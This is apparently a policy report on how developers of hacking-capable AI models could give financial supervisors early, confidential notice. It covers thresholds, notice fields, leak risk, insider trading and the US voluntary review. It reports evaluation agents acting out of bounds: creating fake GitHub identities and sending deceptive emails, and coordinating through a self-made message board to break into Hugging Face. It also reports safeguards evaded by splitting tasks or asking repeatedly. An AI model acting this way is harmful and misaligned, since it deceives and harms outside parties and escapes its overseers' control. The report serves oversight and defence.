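Judging a model also depends on someone being able to run the tests. AISI stopped its riskiest tests in the summer, after AI agents used their internet access during an evaluation to act against real people and organisations. The agents created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its work only around 1 October. If a dangerous model had arrived in September, Britain would have lacked some of the tests best suited to recognising it.

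### The classified American benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (full text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), which set up a voluntary review of new models. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not mention computing power.

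The Director of the NSA makes the decision about the threshold and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Treasury Secretary helps design the process but is not on that list. The NSA can still ask for the Treasury's opinion, but the Treasury, which represents the financial system, has no guaranteed say in which models count as dangerous.

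If the benchmark were published, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on it, and the tasks might teach attackers something. But keeping it secret means outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. In July, less than a month before the agencies' deadline, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the old ways of measuring AI's hacking abilities no longer worked.

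The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, leaving the final decision to the government. These centres have secure premises and do not depend on money from AI developers. Adding an assessor would take more time, though, which is scarce when a release date is near.

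Some details of the wider framework have leaked. It covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's source said that the officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered among the things the public did not know.

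If "state of the art" means the best available, the second developer to reach a dangerous level might not have to give notice. This exemption is defensible when the first model is already on general sale, because the second adds little to the danger. It would be a mistake when the first is restricted to a few trusted partners, as Mythos Preview was, and the second is released to everyone.

### Developers' own thresholds

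Developers see their models first, so their own thresholds could prompt the earliest warnings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development.

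In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that OpenAI had delayed its model Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. An internal threshold can evidently delay a commercial product. It is less clear what a bank supervisor should conclude from the word "critical". Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which does not fit easily with the 2025 definition of "critical". OpenAI may have tested a different version, changed the definition, or tested the model harder than Irregular did.

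Crossing one of these thresholds mostly determines which safeguards the company applies and does not necessarily lead to a notice. Google DeepMind went a little further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The company still decides which risks are material and whether its own mitigations are good enough.

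Mythos Preview is the clearest example of why formal thresholds may not be enough. Anthropic held the model back even though its safety policy didn't require this, so a supervisor who relied only on the thresholds might not have heard about the model that started the debate. Another company might not use the same good judgement.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The reported American framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan notes that this exempts the Chinese models that most worry US officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including them would not help much, because the scheme is voluntary and Chinese developers have little reason to submit models to the NSA.

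Leading open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the cyber ranges. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US testing body, rated GLM-5.2's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which points to a gap of about six months.

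Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it, ban a customer or add a safeguard. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was the weakest of the three.

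Authorities can test foreign models that are already available to the public. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It did much worse at building exploits. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 on average. The two institutes produced this assessment in a week without early notice from anyone, but they could run only some of their tests, and banks had little time to act on the result because the weights were due within four days.

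The preceding closed model is a better source of warning. Based on AISI's measured gap, if a closed model crosses a threshold in April, banks can expect a similar open-weight model without safeguards between August and November. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though less reliably than Mythos Preview did. A notice about a closed model could therefore include an estimated date for its open-weight equivalent. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, so the date would be a planning assumption.

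### Use inside the company before release

A threshold tied to release can trigger notice too late if the developer is already using the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. During that time, someone could have stolen the model, or it could have caused damage itself.

OpenAI has already had an incident of this kind. Nolan reports that in early May, agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another when they could not complete their security tasks under the normal rules. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. The agents eventually broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The break-in did not depend on the model being released, and the victim could just as easily have been a bank.

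The American framework does not really address this. The order lets developers ask the government about models still under development, but officials reportedly told companies to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, would require disclosure of any system that meets the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. That rule would cover the OpenAI case only if the company measured the model's abilities before using it. It would also produce more notices about unfinished versions, including some that are never released. For a central bank, that seems an acceptable nuisance, provided it does not pass every notice on to the banks.

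### Financial exposure

None of these thresholds measures how much damage a model could do to the financial system. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) identified the danger as "correlated exposures" at the suppliers, software and infrastructure that many firms share, but he did not offer a way to measure them.

Such a measure would need to account for both the software the model can exploit and the software banks use. For a given piece of software, a supervisor could multiply three numbers: the chance that the model can produce a working exploit, the share of the country's payments that pass through banks using the software, and the number of days those banks need to install a patch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 50% chance against a browser used by banks that handle 90% of payments, and that those banks patch it in three days.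 The score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3, or 1.35. If the model has only a 20% chance against an old accounting package used by banks that handle 20% of payments, but patching takes 60 days, the score is 0.2 × 0.2 × 60, or 2.4. The package is the greater worry because it takes so much longer to patch, even though the model is less likely to exploit it and fewer payments pass through the banks that use it.

The data for this are scattered. AISI's ranges are invented networks, so a model's success on them does not show which products banks should fix. The Chrome test is more useful because it uses real software that many banks have. EU rules already require financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, and in July the British Treasury was about to designate the first "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Both schemes identify companies,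 but a supervisor would also need to know which software components their products contain. Bailey also pointed out that some important suppliers may not meet the threshold for designation.

No single party has enough information to judge whether a model threatens financial stability. The developer knows which systems its model can break into but not which ones the banks use, while supervisors know something about the banks' systems but nothing about the model. They would have to exchange information, and the combined list of vulnerable systems would be very useful to an attacker. The list would also be incomplete, because a model may find its most serious flaw after testing ends.

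The thresholds do not cover market risk. The Anthropic plug-ins that drove down software share prices in early 2026 were additions to an existing product, and no test of computing power or hacking ability would have flagged them.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Wherever an authority sets the threshold, it will sometimes warn about a harmless model or fail to warn about a dangerous one. The threshold should therefore depend on what each mistake costs. If a needless warning costs C and a useful one prevents losses of L, a warning is worthwhile when its probability of being useful is greater than C divided by L. Suppose a needless warning costs banks £20 million in staff time, and a missed one costs them £2 billion in preventable damage. The banks should then want a warning about any model with more than a 1% chance of causing that damage. These figures are invented, but a fairly low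 threshold makes sense because the losses from a system-wide failure are so large.

However, the formula ignores the effect of earlier warnings. Security staff who have given up weekends for several false alarms will respond more slowly to the next warning, and rushed patches can cause outages. Suppose that in April an authority had promised to warn banks about every model able to complete The Last Ones. By late July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had done so, and the banks would have received at least five warnings in under four months. If the threshold had been Zero Energy instead, the banks would have received no warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94% in Irregular's simulated network attacks.

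A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, and later models beat that trend. By next spring, most new models may reach a score that only one exceptional model reaches this spring.

Authorities can avoid much of the difficulty by using different thresholds for different recipients. A confidential notice to a central bank takes only a few hours to read, so the threshold for sending one can be low, and even a crude measure such as computing power is good enough as a first filter. An alert to thousands of banks should require stronger evidence, ideally that the model can exploit software they run.

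The alarm over Mythos Preview would probably have passed that stricter test, since the model could write working exploits and had found flaws in operating systems and browsers that banks use. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some of them pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks. For a bank, though, the similar scores were a reason to worry more, because they meant a second company had a model this capable.

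## What a notice would contain and how it would be kept confidential

When a model crosses a threshold, someone has to give the authorities a written notice. The known warnings about Mythos Preview in April 2026 were conversations. A written notice could fit on a page or two, because bank supervisors have little use for most of what developers measure. They mainly need to know when attackers might get the model, which software it threatens and how far repairs have progressed. Attackers and share traders would want the same information, so whoever designs the form also has to plan how to keep it confidential.

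### Proposals since 2024

The most detailed proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, before the models that caused the alarm existed. It proposes that developers report dangerous abilities to a coordinating office in the US government, which would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies able to act on them. The idea comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a patch before publishing. CISA would lead the defenders against cyber attack, and the Treasury's cybersecurity office would belong to the same group, so the financial side of government would have had a regular source of warnings. A companion IAPS memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered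 Threats To National Security*, proposes giving the coordinating job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency.

Under the 2024 proposal, a report would identify the developer and the model and state how sensitive the information is. It would give the results of all tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards in place or planned, the plan for responding to an incident, and details of the computing power used in training. The developer would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because thieves could use them to build a competing model. A central bank does not need that information or the location of the chips.

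The proposed report has no fields for the planned release date, the software that the model can break into, or the unpatched flaws. These omissions are understandable in a general form that also had to cover biological weapons, but a bank would act on this information.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would handle more than one report a week. They worried that vague definitions would lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to hold back for fear that the law would not protect them. They expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies. Few of those companies' models would need a notice to a central bank, so a scheme limited to financial stability should be much easier to run.

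More recent proposals deal with parts of the problem. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a standard report for flaws that outside researchers find in AI systems, and a centre that sends each report to everyone affected. Many such reports would concern models already on sale, but a supervisor could learn from them where a developer's safeguards tend to fail. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, wants the rules for early access, including who is eligible, to be public and the technical details to stay secret.

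In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A bank could do little with that information, but it might help a central bank guess how soon the next warning will come.

### What a supervisor would want to know

A notice would give the model's **release date and stages**. Banks schedule their software updates, so a supervisor who knows the date can ask them to finish urgent updates before the release. Public statements often omit the date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it was still declining to say when the broad release would come (Axios,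 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so a bank that relied on public statements had 27 days' warning that a dangerous model might be coming but did not know the release date.

Many launches happen in stages. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions first to a group of testers, then to defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. A notice should give a date for each stage, or a range of dates if the developer is still testing.

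A notice would list who gets access to the model first, so that a central bank could check the list against the companies its banks depend on. If the list omitted a payment processor that serves 200 small banks, for example, the central bank could ask the developer to add it. Central banks could not have done this check with the public list for Project Glasswing, because Anthropic named only eleven of its roughly 50 first partners.

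**Cyber capability compared with the previous model.** Comparing the two models on the same test, with the same computing budget, shows a banker how much has changed, whereas a score of 70% alone would mean little. System cards already make such comparisons well. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests, and does much better than Opus 5 on almost all of those in the card. Two of the tests, Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz, use real software, so a bank can learn something from them about its own browsers and open-source components.

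System cards are too long and come too late. That card runs to more than 200 pages, and OpenAI promised Astra's card only "at launch". A notice could give the main comparison weeks earlier in two or three lines. It would also help to use plain wording, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) did on release day when it explained the label "critical" in a sentence that a bank's board could understand.

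A notice could reasonably identify the affected software by class, such as "web browsers" or "remote-access products". From the class, a bank can work out which of its teams should be working on patches. If the notice gave the exact product and version, a leak would show attackers where to look, while a term as broad as "widely used software" would not help the banks.

A notice should give separate counts of the vulnerabilities that someone has confirmed, those the software's makers know about and those they have patched, because a single total would include false alarms. It should also give expected repair dates for those still unpatched.

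Some banks would object to sharing even this much. AFME, which lobbies for banks in Europe's financial markets, argues that firms must be allowed to patch a vulnerability before they disclose anything about it, "even to a regulator". AFME was writing about the reports that financial firms have to make. If developers followed the same rule, this field would always be empty, because it exists to tell supervisors about flaws that nobody has repaired. Sharing counts and dates for a whole class of software would also tell an attacker little that they could not guess.

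The notice should explain what the safeguards block, how testers got around them, and how much an attacker gains by doing so. This last point was in dispute when the US government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities at issue minor and said rival models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

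Safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake such work for misuse, even when it had nothing to do with security, according to Axios. If a customer has connected its own software to the model, a task flagged this way stops. A bank that runs overnight jobs through such a connection would want to know about this risk before launch day.

The notice should name a contact who can answer urgent technical questions at night and at weekends, and give a second number in case the first fails. The contact should also send corrections. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Fable was the version for the wider public, so a supervisor who relied on the wrong label could have misjudged how many people would have the abilities shown.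 OpenAI (2026) was still adding to Astra's card at the end of September, almost four weeks after the launch. Each notice should therefore be numbered and give the date of the next update.

### A sample notice

The notice below is invented, including the company, the model and all the figures. Readers may share a notice labelled "TLP:AMBER+STRICT" only inside their own organisation.

| Field | Invented entry |
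|---|---|
| Marking | TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Market-sensitive: readers must not trade on this information |
| Notice | No. 1, 1 March 2027. Next update 12 March, or within 24 hours of any change |
| Developer and model | Larkfield AI, Heron 3 |
| Release | 15 March: 40 trusted partners. 12 April, after US markets close: all paying customers. No plan to publish the weights |
| First access | The partners include six banks and one payment processor. Full list attached |
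| Cyber capability | Took over a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts. Heron 2 managed 2 of 10 with the same budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody was defending the network |
| Software at risk | Web browsers, Linux server components, remote-access products |
| Unpatched flaws | 46 confirmed serious flaws, all known to the makers. Patches available for 31 and due by 26 March for 11. No date for the other 4, all in remote-access products |
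| Safeguards | Heron 3 refuses to build working attacks. Testers got past this in 3 of 200 attempts by splitting the task into harmless-looking parts. Fix due 2 April. Safeguards may also interrupt legitimate patch testing |
| Urgent contact | Duty officer, day and night. Two telephone numbers attached |

A supervisor who received this notice would have six weeks before the general release. The four flaws with no repair date deserve attention first. Banks have no patches to install for these, so the supervisor could ask whether they can operate for a few days with remote access switched off. For the other 42, the supervisor need only remind banks to patch them and set a deadline. The line about the undefended network should keep readers from concluding that Heron 3 can break into a large bank seven times out of ten.

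### Keeping vulnerability details from attackers

A regulator is not the only place where a notice could leak. The March leak about Mythos exposed about 3,000 unpublished files on Anthropic's own website, according to ShareCompare. Still, every extra recipient adds some risk, and the risk grows quickly with the length of the list. If each recipient has a small chance p of leaking the notice, and the recipients act independently, the chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is

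1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a notice. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with 50 recipients and more than 99% with 5,000. The 0.1% figure is a guess, but authorities should assume that anything they send to thousands of banks will become public.

An authority can therefore prepare several versions of the same notice and put the dangerous details only in those with few readers. Security teams already have a set of labels for this, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which tells recipients how far they may pass something on. The versions of a notice might look like this:

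| Version | Readers | Contents | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A few named specialists at the central bank and the national cyber agency | Everything, including product names | TLP:RED, for the named readers only |
| Supervisory | Bank supervisors and the finance ministry | The fields in the sample notice | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, for the reader's organisation only |
| Bank alert | Security teams at all banks and their main suppliers | Classes of software, available patches and a deadline, without the developer's name or release date | TLP:GREEN, for the professional community but not the public |
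| Public | Everyone | A summary after release | TLP:CLEAR, no limits |

The bank alert would do little harm if it leaked, but it would be less useful, because a bank that doesn't know the reason for a deadline may not take it seriously. Some readers would also guess which model had prompted the alert.

TLP labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own. O'Brien and colleagues discuss several stronger protections in American law. An exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so an agency could refuse a journalist's request for the notice. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information is a stricter category that also prevents most sharing outside government. An agency could also sign an agreement in which the developer promises to provide complete and accurate information, and the agency promises to use it only for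 agreed purposes and to report any breach. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government's access to models is also subject to confidentiality and insider-risk protections. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, these protections matter to developers who fear public disclosure requests and foreign spies.

To share a notice, agencies need a secure channel as well as a label. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that American states could exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. Using an existing platform would save time, and its users already handle confidential material. But the platform would hold many developers' reports in one place, which would make it an attractive target.

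### Classified results and bank supervisors

Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so officials cannot show its results to anyone without a security clearance, and many supervisors and bank security staff lack one. Clearing more people takes months, so it would not help with a release a few weeks away.

Intelligence agencies have a quicker method, the tear line. They write the secret report, then add a short unclassified summary below a line so that they can share the lower part with recipients who lack clearance. For a frontier model, the lower part might read: "This model can exploit common web browsers without expert help. Install all browser updates by 9 April." The text does not reveal how the NSA tested the model. But the supervisor cannot check the evidence and has to trust the agency.

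Once a supervisor passes a warning to a bank, American law offers another protection, the bank-examination privilege. It lets a regulator keep its confidential communications with a bank out of court cases, so that both sides can speak frankly. Shah argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the privilege could cover written summaries of AI warnings. Shah expects officials to resist writing anything down because litigants can demand written records. The privilege only partly answers that worry, because it protects a regulator's opinions and advice better than plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. A supervisor's view that a bank patches its software too slowly would probably stay private, but a table of the developer's test results might not.

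Listed banks must also tell investors about material cybersecurity risks, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. Shah points out that a private warning from senior officials could alert a bank to such a risk. A bank that receives a confidential notice may therefore need to check whether its public statements are still accurate, and to revise them without revealing the notice. General wording about the growing abilities of AI models would often be enough, but the supervisor should agree on the wording with the bank's lawyers when it sends the notice.

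### When a release date is inside information

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With investors this unsure of the company's value, news of an unusually strong or disappointing model could move the share price a lot. Such news could also move the shares of Google's parent company, Microsoft and Meta, which have been listed for much longer.

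A notice can also affect the shares of companies it does not mention. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that software and security shares fell after the announcement of Project Glasswing, even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners. Employees of those partners who knew about the project before the announcement had information that could have mattered to investors in their own companies.

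To convict someone of insider trading in the United States, prosecutors must show that the defendant traded on material, non-public information and broke a duty of trust, as Axelrod and Engelmyer explain in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its likely size. Suppose an official reads that a model has an 80% chance of launching next week, and expects the launch to cut a security company's share price by 6%. The expected fall is 0.8 × 6%, or 4.8%, which many investors would want to know about.

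The official could be liable for insider trading even if he does not work for the company whose shares he sells. Under the misappropriation theory, which Fortune (2022) describes, an outsider breaks the law if he trades on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The SEC extended this theory when it sued Matthew Panuwat, a drug-company employee who used confidential news about his employer to trade in Incyte, another company in the same field. The SEC won, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. By the same reasoning, a central bank employee could be liable for selling CrowdStrike shares after reading confidential information about an Anthropic model.

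Officials' family members could also trade on what they see in a notice. O'Melveny's *Insider Trading by Personal Betrayal* (July 2026) describes charges against a former footballer, Justin Jennings, who allegedly made over $2.7 million by trading on information from his partner's work laptop. The case may test which relationships create a duty not to trade. It is also a good reason not to let officials read notices at home.

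Even an unlisted developer's plans are valuable, because people bet on model release dates in prediction markets. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, who allegedly used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reported that Google said he had found the marketing material with a tool available to all its employees. An agency that stored notices on a drive open to all its staff would run the same risk.

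It is less certain that prosecutors could use ordinary fraud laws against an official who used a notice to place bets. Mondaq reports that an appeals court overturned the fraud conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former employee of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea, because the government had not shown that the information he used had commercial value to the company. A notice may have no commercial value to a central bank, even if it is valuable to the developer. Prosecutors have nevertheless charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, and he has pleaded not guilty.

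More specific laws reduce this uncertainty. The STOCK Act of 2012 forbids members of Congress and federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs for private profit. The "Eddie Murphy Rule" applies a similar ban to government information in commodity markets. Best Law Firms' *Insider Trading Cases Flourish* traces the rule to the 1983 film *Trading Places*. British and EU law forbids insider dealing and lets people pass on inside information only in the normal course of their work.

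### Selective disclosure and limits on trading

In the United States, Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") allows a listed developer to send a notice to the Fed without publishing it. The rule requires a company that intentionally gives material information to brokers, fund managers or certain shareholders to publish it at the same time. It does not cover disclosures to a government agency acting as a regulator.

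Sending a notice directly to a bank is riskier, because large banks own brokers and fund managers. Regulation FD exempts disclosures to recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a developer should get the bank's agreement before sending anything. A notice sent only to the bank's security team under such an agreement should be safe.

Recipients also need limits on trading, because keeping a notice confidential does not stop them from trading on it themselves. Companies already use event blackouts, which bar employees who know about a coming deal or cyber incident from trading. OnlyCFO's *Did I Commit Insider Trading?* describes blackouts that last until 24 to 48 hours after the company makes the news public. An agency could apply the same rule to everyone who reads a notice, and keep a list of readers so that investigators know whom to question if a share price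 moves suspiciously. The blackout should cover trading in software and security companies as well as the developer.

Banks have to separate the security staff who read notices from their traders. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) notes that American brokers and investment advisers must already have procedures to prevent the misuse of inside information, even if nobody trades on it. It also warns about AI tools that can reach such information. If a security analyst pastes a notice into the bank's internal chatbot, a trader who asks the chatbot a related question might see it. Traders will also guess that something is coming if the bank suddenly forbids them to deal in a developer's shares. Banks therefore often begin with a confidential watch list, which lets compliance staff monitor trades without telling the traders.

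The developer could avoid much of this by announcing the release date to everyone at once. The date would no longer be inside information, and knowing it would not help attackers much, since they could not use the model any sooner. Developers would dislike announcing it, because rivals could time their own launches to compete and missing a public date is embarrassing. The test results and unpatched flaws would still have to stay secret, but far fewer people need to see those.

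## The voluntary 30-day review in the United States

The US government has no standard form for early notice of an AI model that could threaten financial stability. Executive Order 14409 instead sets out a voluntary review in which developers can show officials a model before release, giving the government access to the model as well as notice of it. The order rules out government approval, but ten days after President Trump signed it, his government used a different legal power to take two models off the market. Critics have since doubted that developers are free to refuse the review.

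### The three steps in the order

Section 3(b) of the order, as published on the White House website, directs officials to design a three-step framework. In the first step, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, meaning one above the NSA's classified threshold. Asking is optional, and the order gives officials no way to find out about a model if its developer doesn't disclose it.

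If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when selected companies get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Press accounts often miss this. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the period as running before public release. The government has not published the finished framework, which may use that simpler rule.

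The government can get a model much earlier if the 30 days are counted back from partner release rather than public release. Larkfield AI, the invented developer in the sample notice above, planned to give its model to 40 partners on 15 March and to all paying customers on 12 April. Under the order, the government could have the model from 13 February, 30 days before the partners and 58 days before the public. If the period ran before public release, officials would get the model on 13 March, two days before the partners. The order does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases to everyone at once. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before its partners got it would still be taking part.

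In the last step, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic had picked the first partners itself. Nobody is known to have warned small banks in April. Section 2(c), a separate part of the order, directs CISA to help operators such as community banks and rural hospitals obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

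Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a bank cannot use it to demand a warning, nor can a developer use it to hold officials to the 30 days.

### The Treasury's role

The Treasury is one of three lead agencies for the framework, alongside the NSA and CISA. This is unusual for a technology review, and it gives the financial system a representative from the start. But the order does not name the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or any other banking regulator. It directs the lead agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they decide whether to include the banking regulators.

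Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could bring the financial regulators into the review without amending the order. The OCC is a bureau of his own department, and he chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the main financial regulators meet. There was little sign in the summer that he was doing so. Six weeks after the order, the Fed's chair was still telling senators that he wanted access to Mythos.

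The procedure would not give a bank supervisor the notice it needs, either. A developer has to reveal when its partners will get the model, because the 30 days count back from that date. The order does not call for the date of the public release, the kinds of software at risk or the number of unpatched flaws. Officials with access to the model could work out some of this themselves, but they would have to know that a supervisor wanted it.

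### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

In May Trump declined to sign an earlier draft of the order because he thought it was too close to regulation. The draft, which leaked, was almost the same as the final order but gave the government up to 90 days for the review. AI companies had asked for 14 days, and the final limit of 30 was a concession to them and to officials who opposed regulation.

Developers dislike delay because their rivals keep improving. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, for hacking tasks. At that rate, the best models improve by about 7% in 14 days, 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90 days. A model that led the field at the start of a 90-day review could easily be behind by the end.

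Testers need some of that time, though. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of a private assessment of whether an OpenAI model could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio got the model on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. An early version, tested with its outer filters switched off, had rarely refused requests it should have refused. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after it started. A 14-day review would have ended on 9 November, leaving three days to check the updated versions.

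Thirty days looks about right for testing a model, fixing a safeguard and testing again. The 90 days in the draft would have been better for banks that patch slowly, but only if someone had told them about the model, and the order does not require anyone to do that.

### The 2023 reporting rule and the CAISI agreements

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, made early notice compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office,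 before the department had finalised the rule.

The Biden scheme gave the government information about models but no access to them and no power to approve them. It could have alerted officials to a large model while the developer was still training it, months before anyone could test its hacking ability. But developers were to send their reports to the Commerce Department, not the Treasury or the Fed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the 2023 order's demands on companies small compared with what Trump's government has since assembled.

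Voluntary testing agreements outlasted Biden's order. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, test models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions too, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought voluntary testing was enough. It cited a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, which would need no new law, for developers to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release.

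The June order gave the main role to the NSA instead. It mentions the Commerce Department only as one of the bodies to consult, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. The NSA knows far more about hacking than CAISI does, so it is a sensible choice for judging a model. The drawback for bank supervisors is that the results of the NSA's benchmark are classified, while CAISI publishes some of its assessments, including those of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

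### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's first big intervention after the order did not rely on it. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone for nearly three weeks.

The review framework was not due until 1 August, so officials had no agreed procedure to follow. According to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the ban was apparently triggered by Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not by a formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called the ban chaotic and thought it might be a preview of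 how the government would regulate AI.

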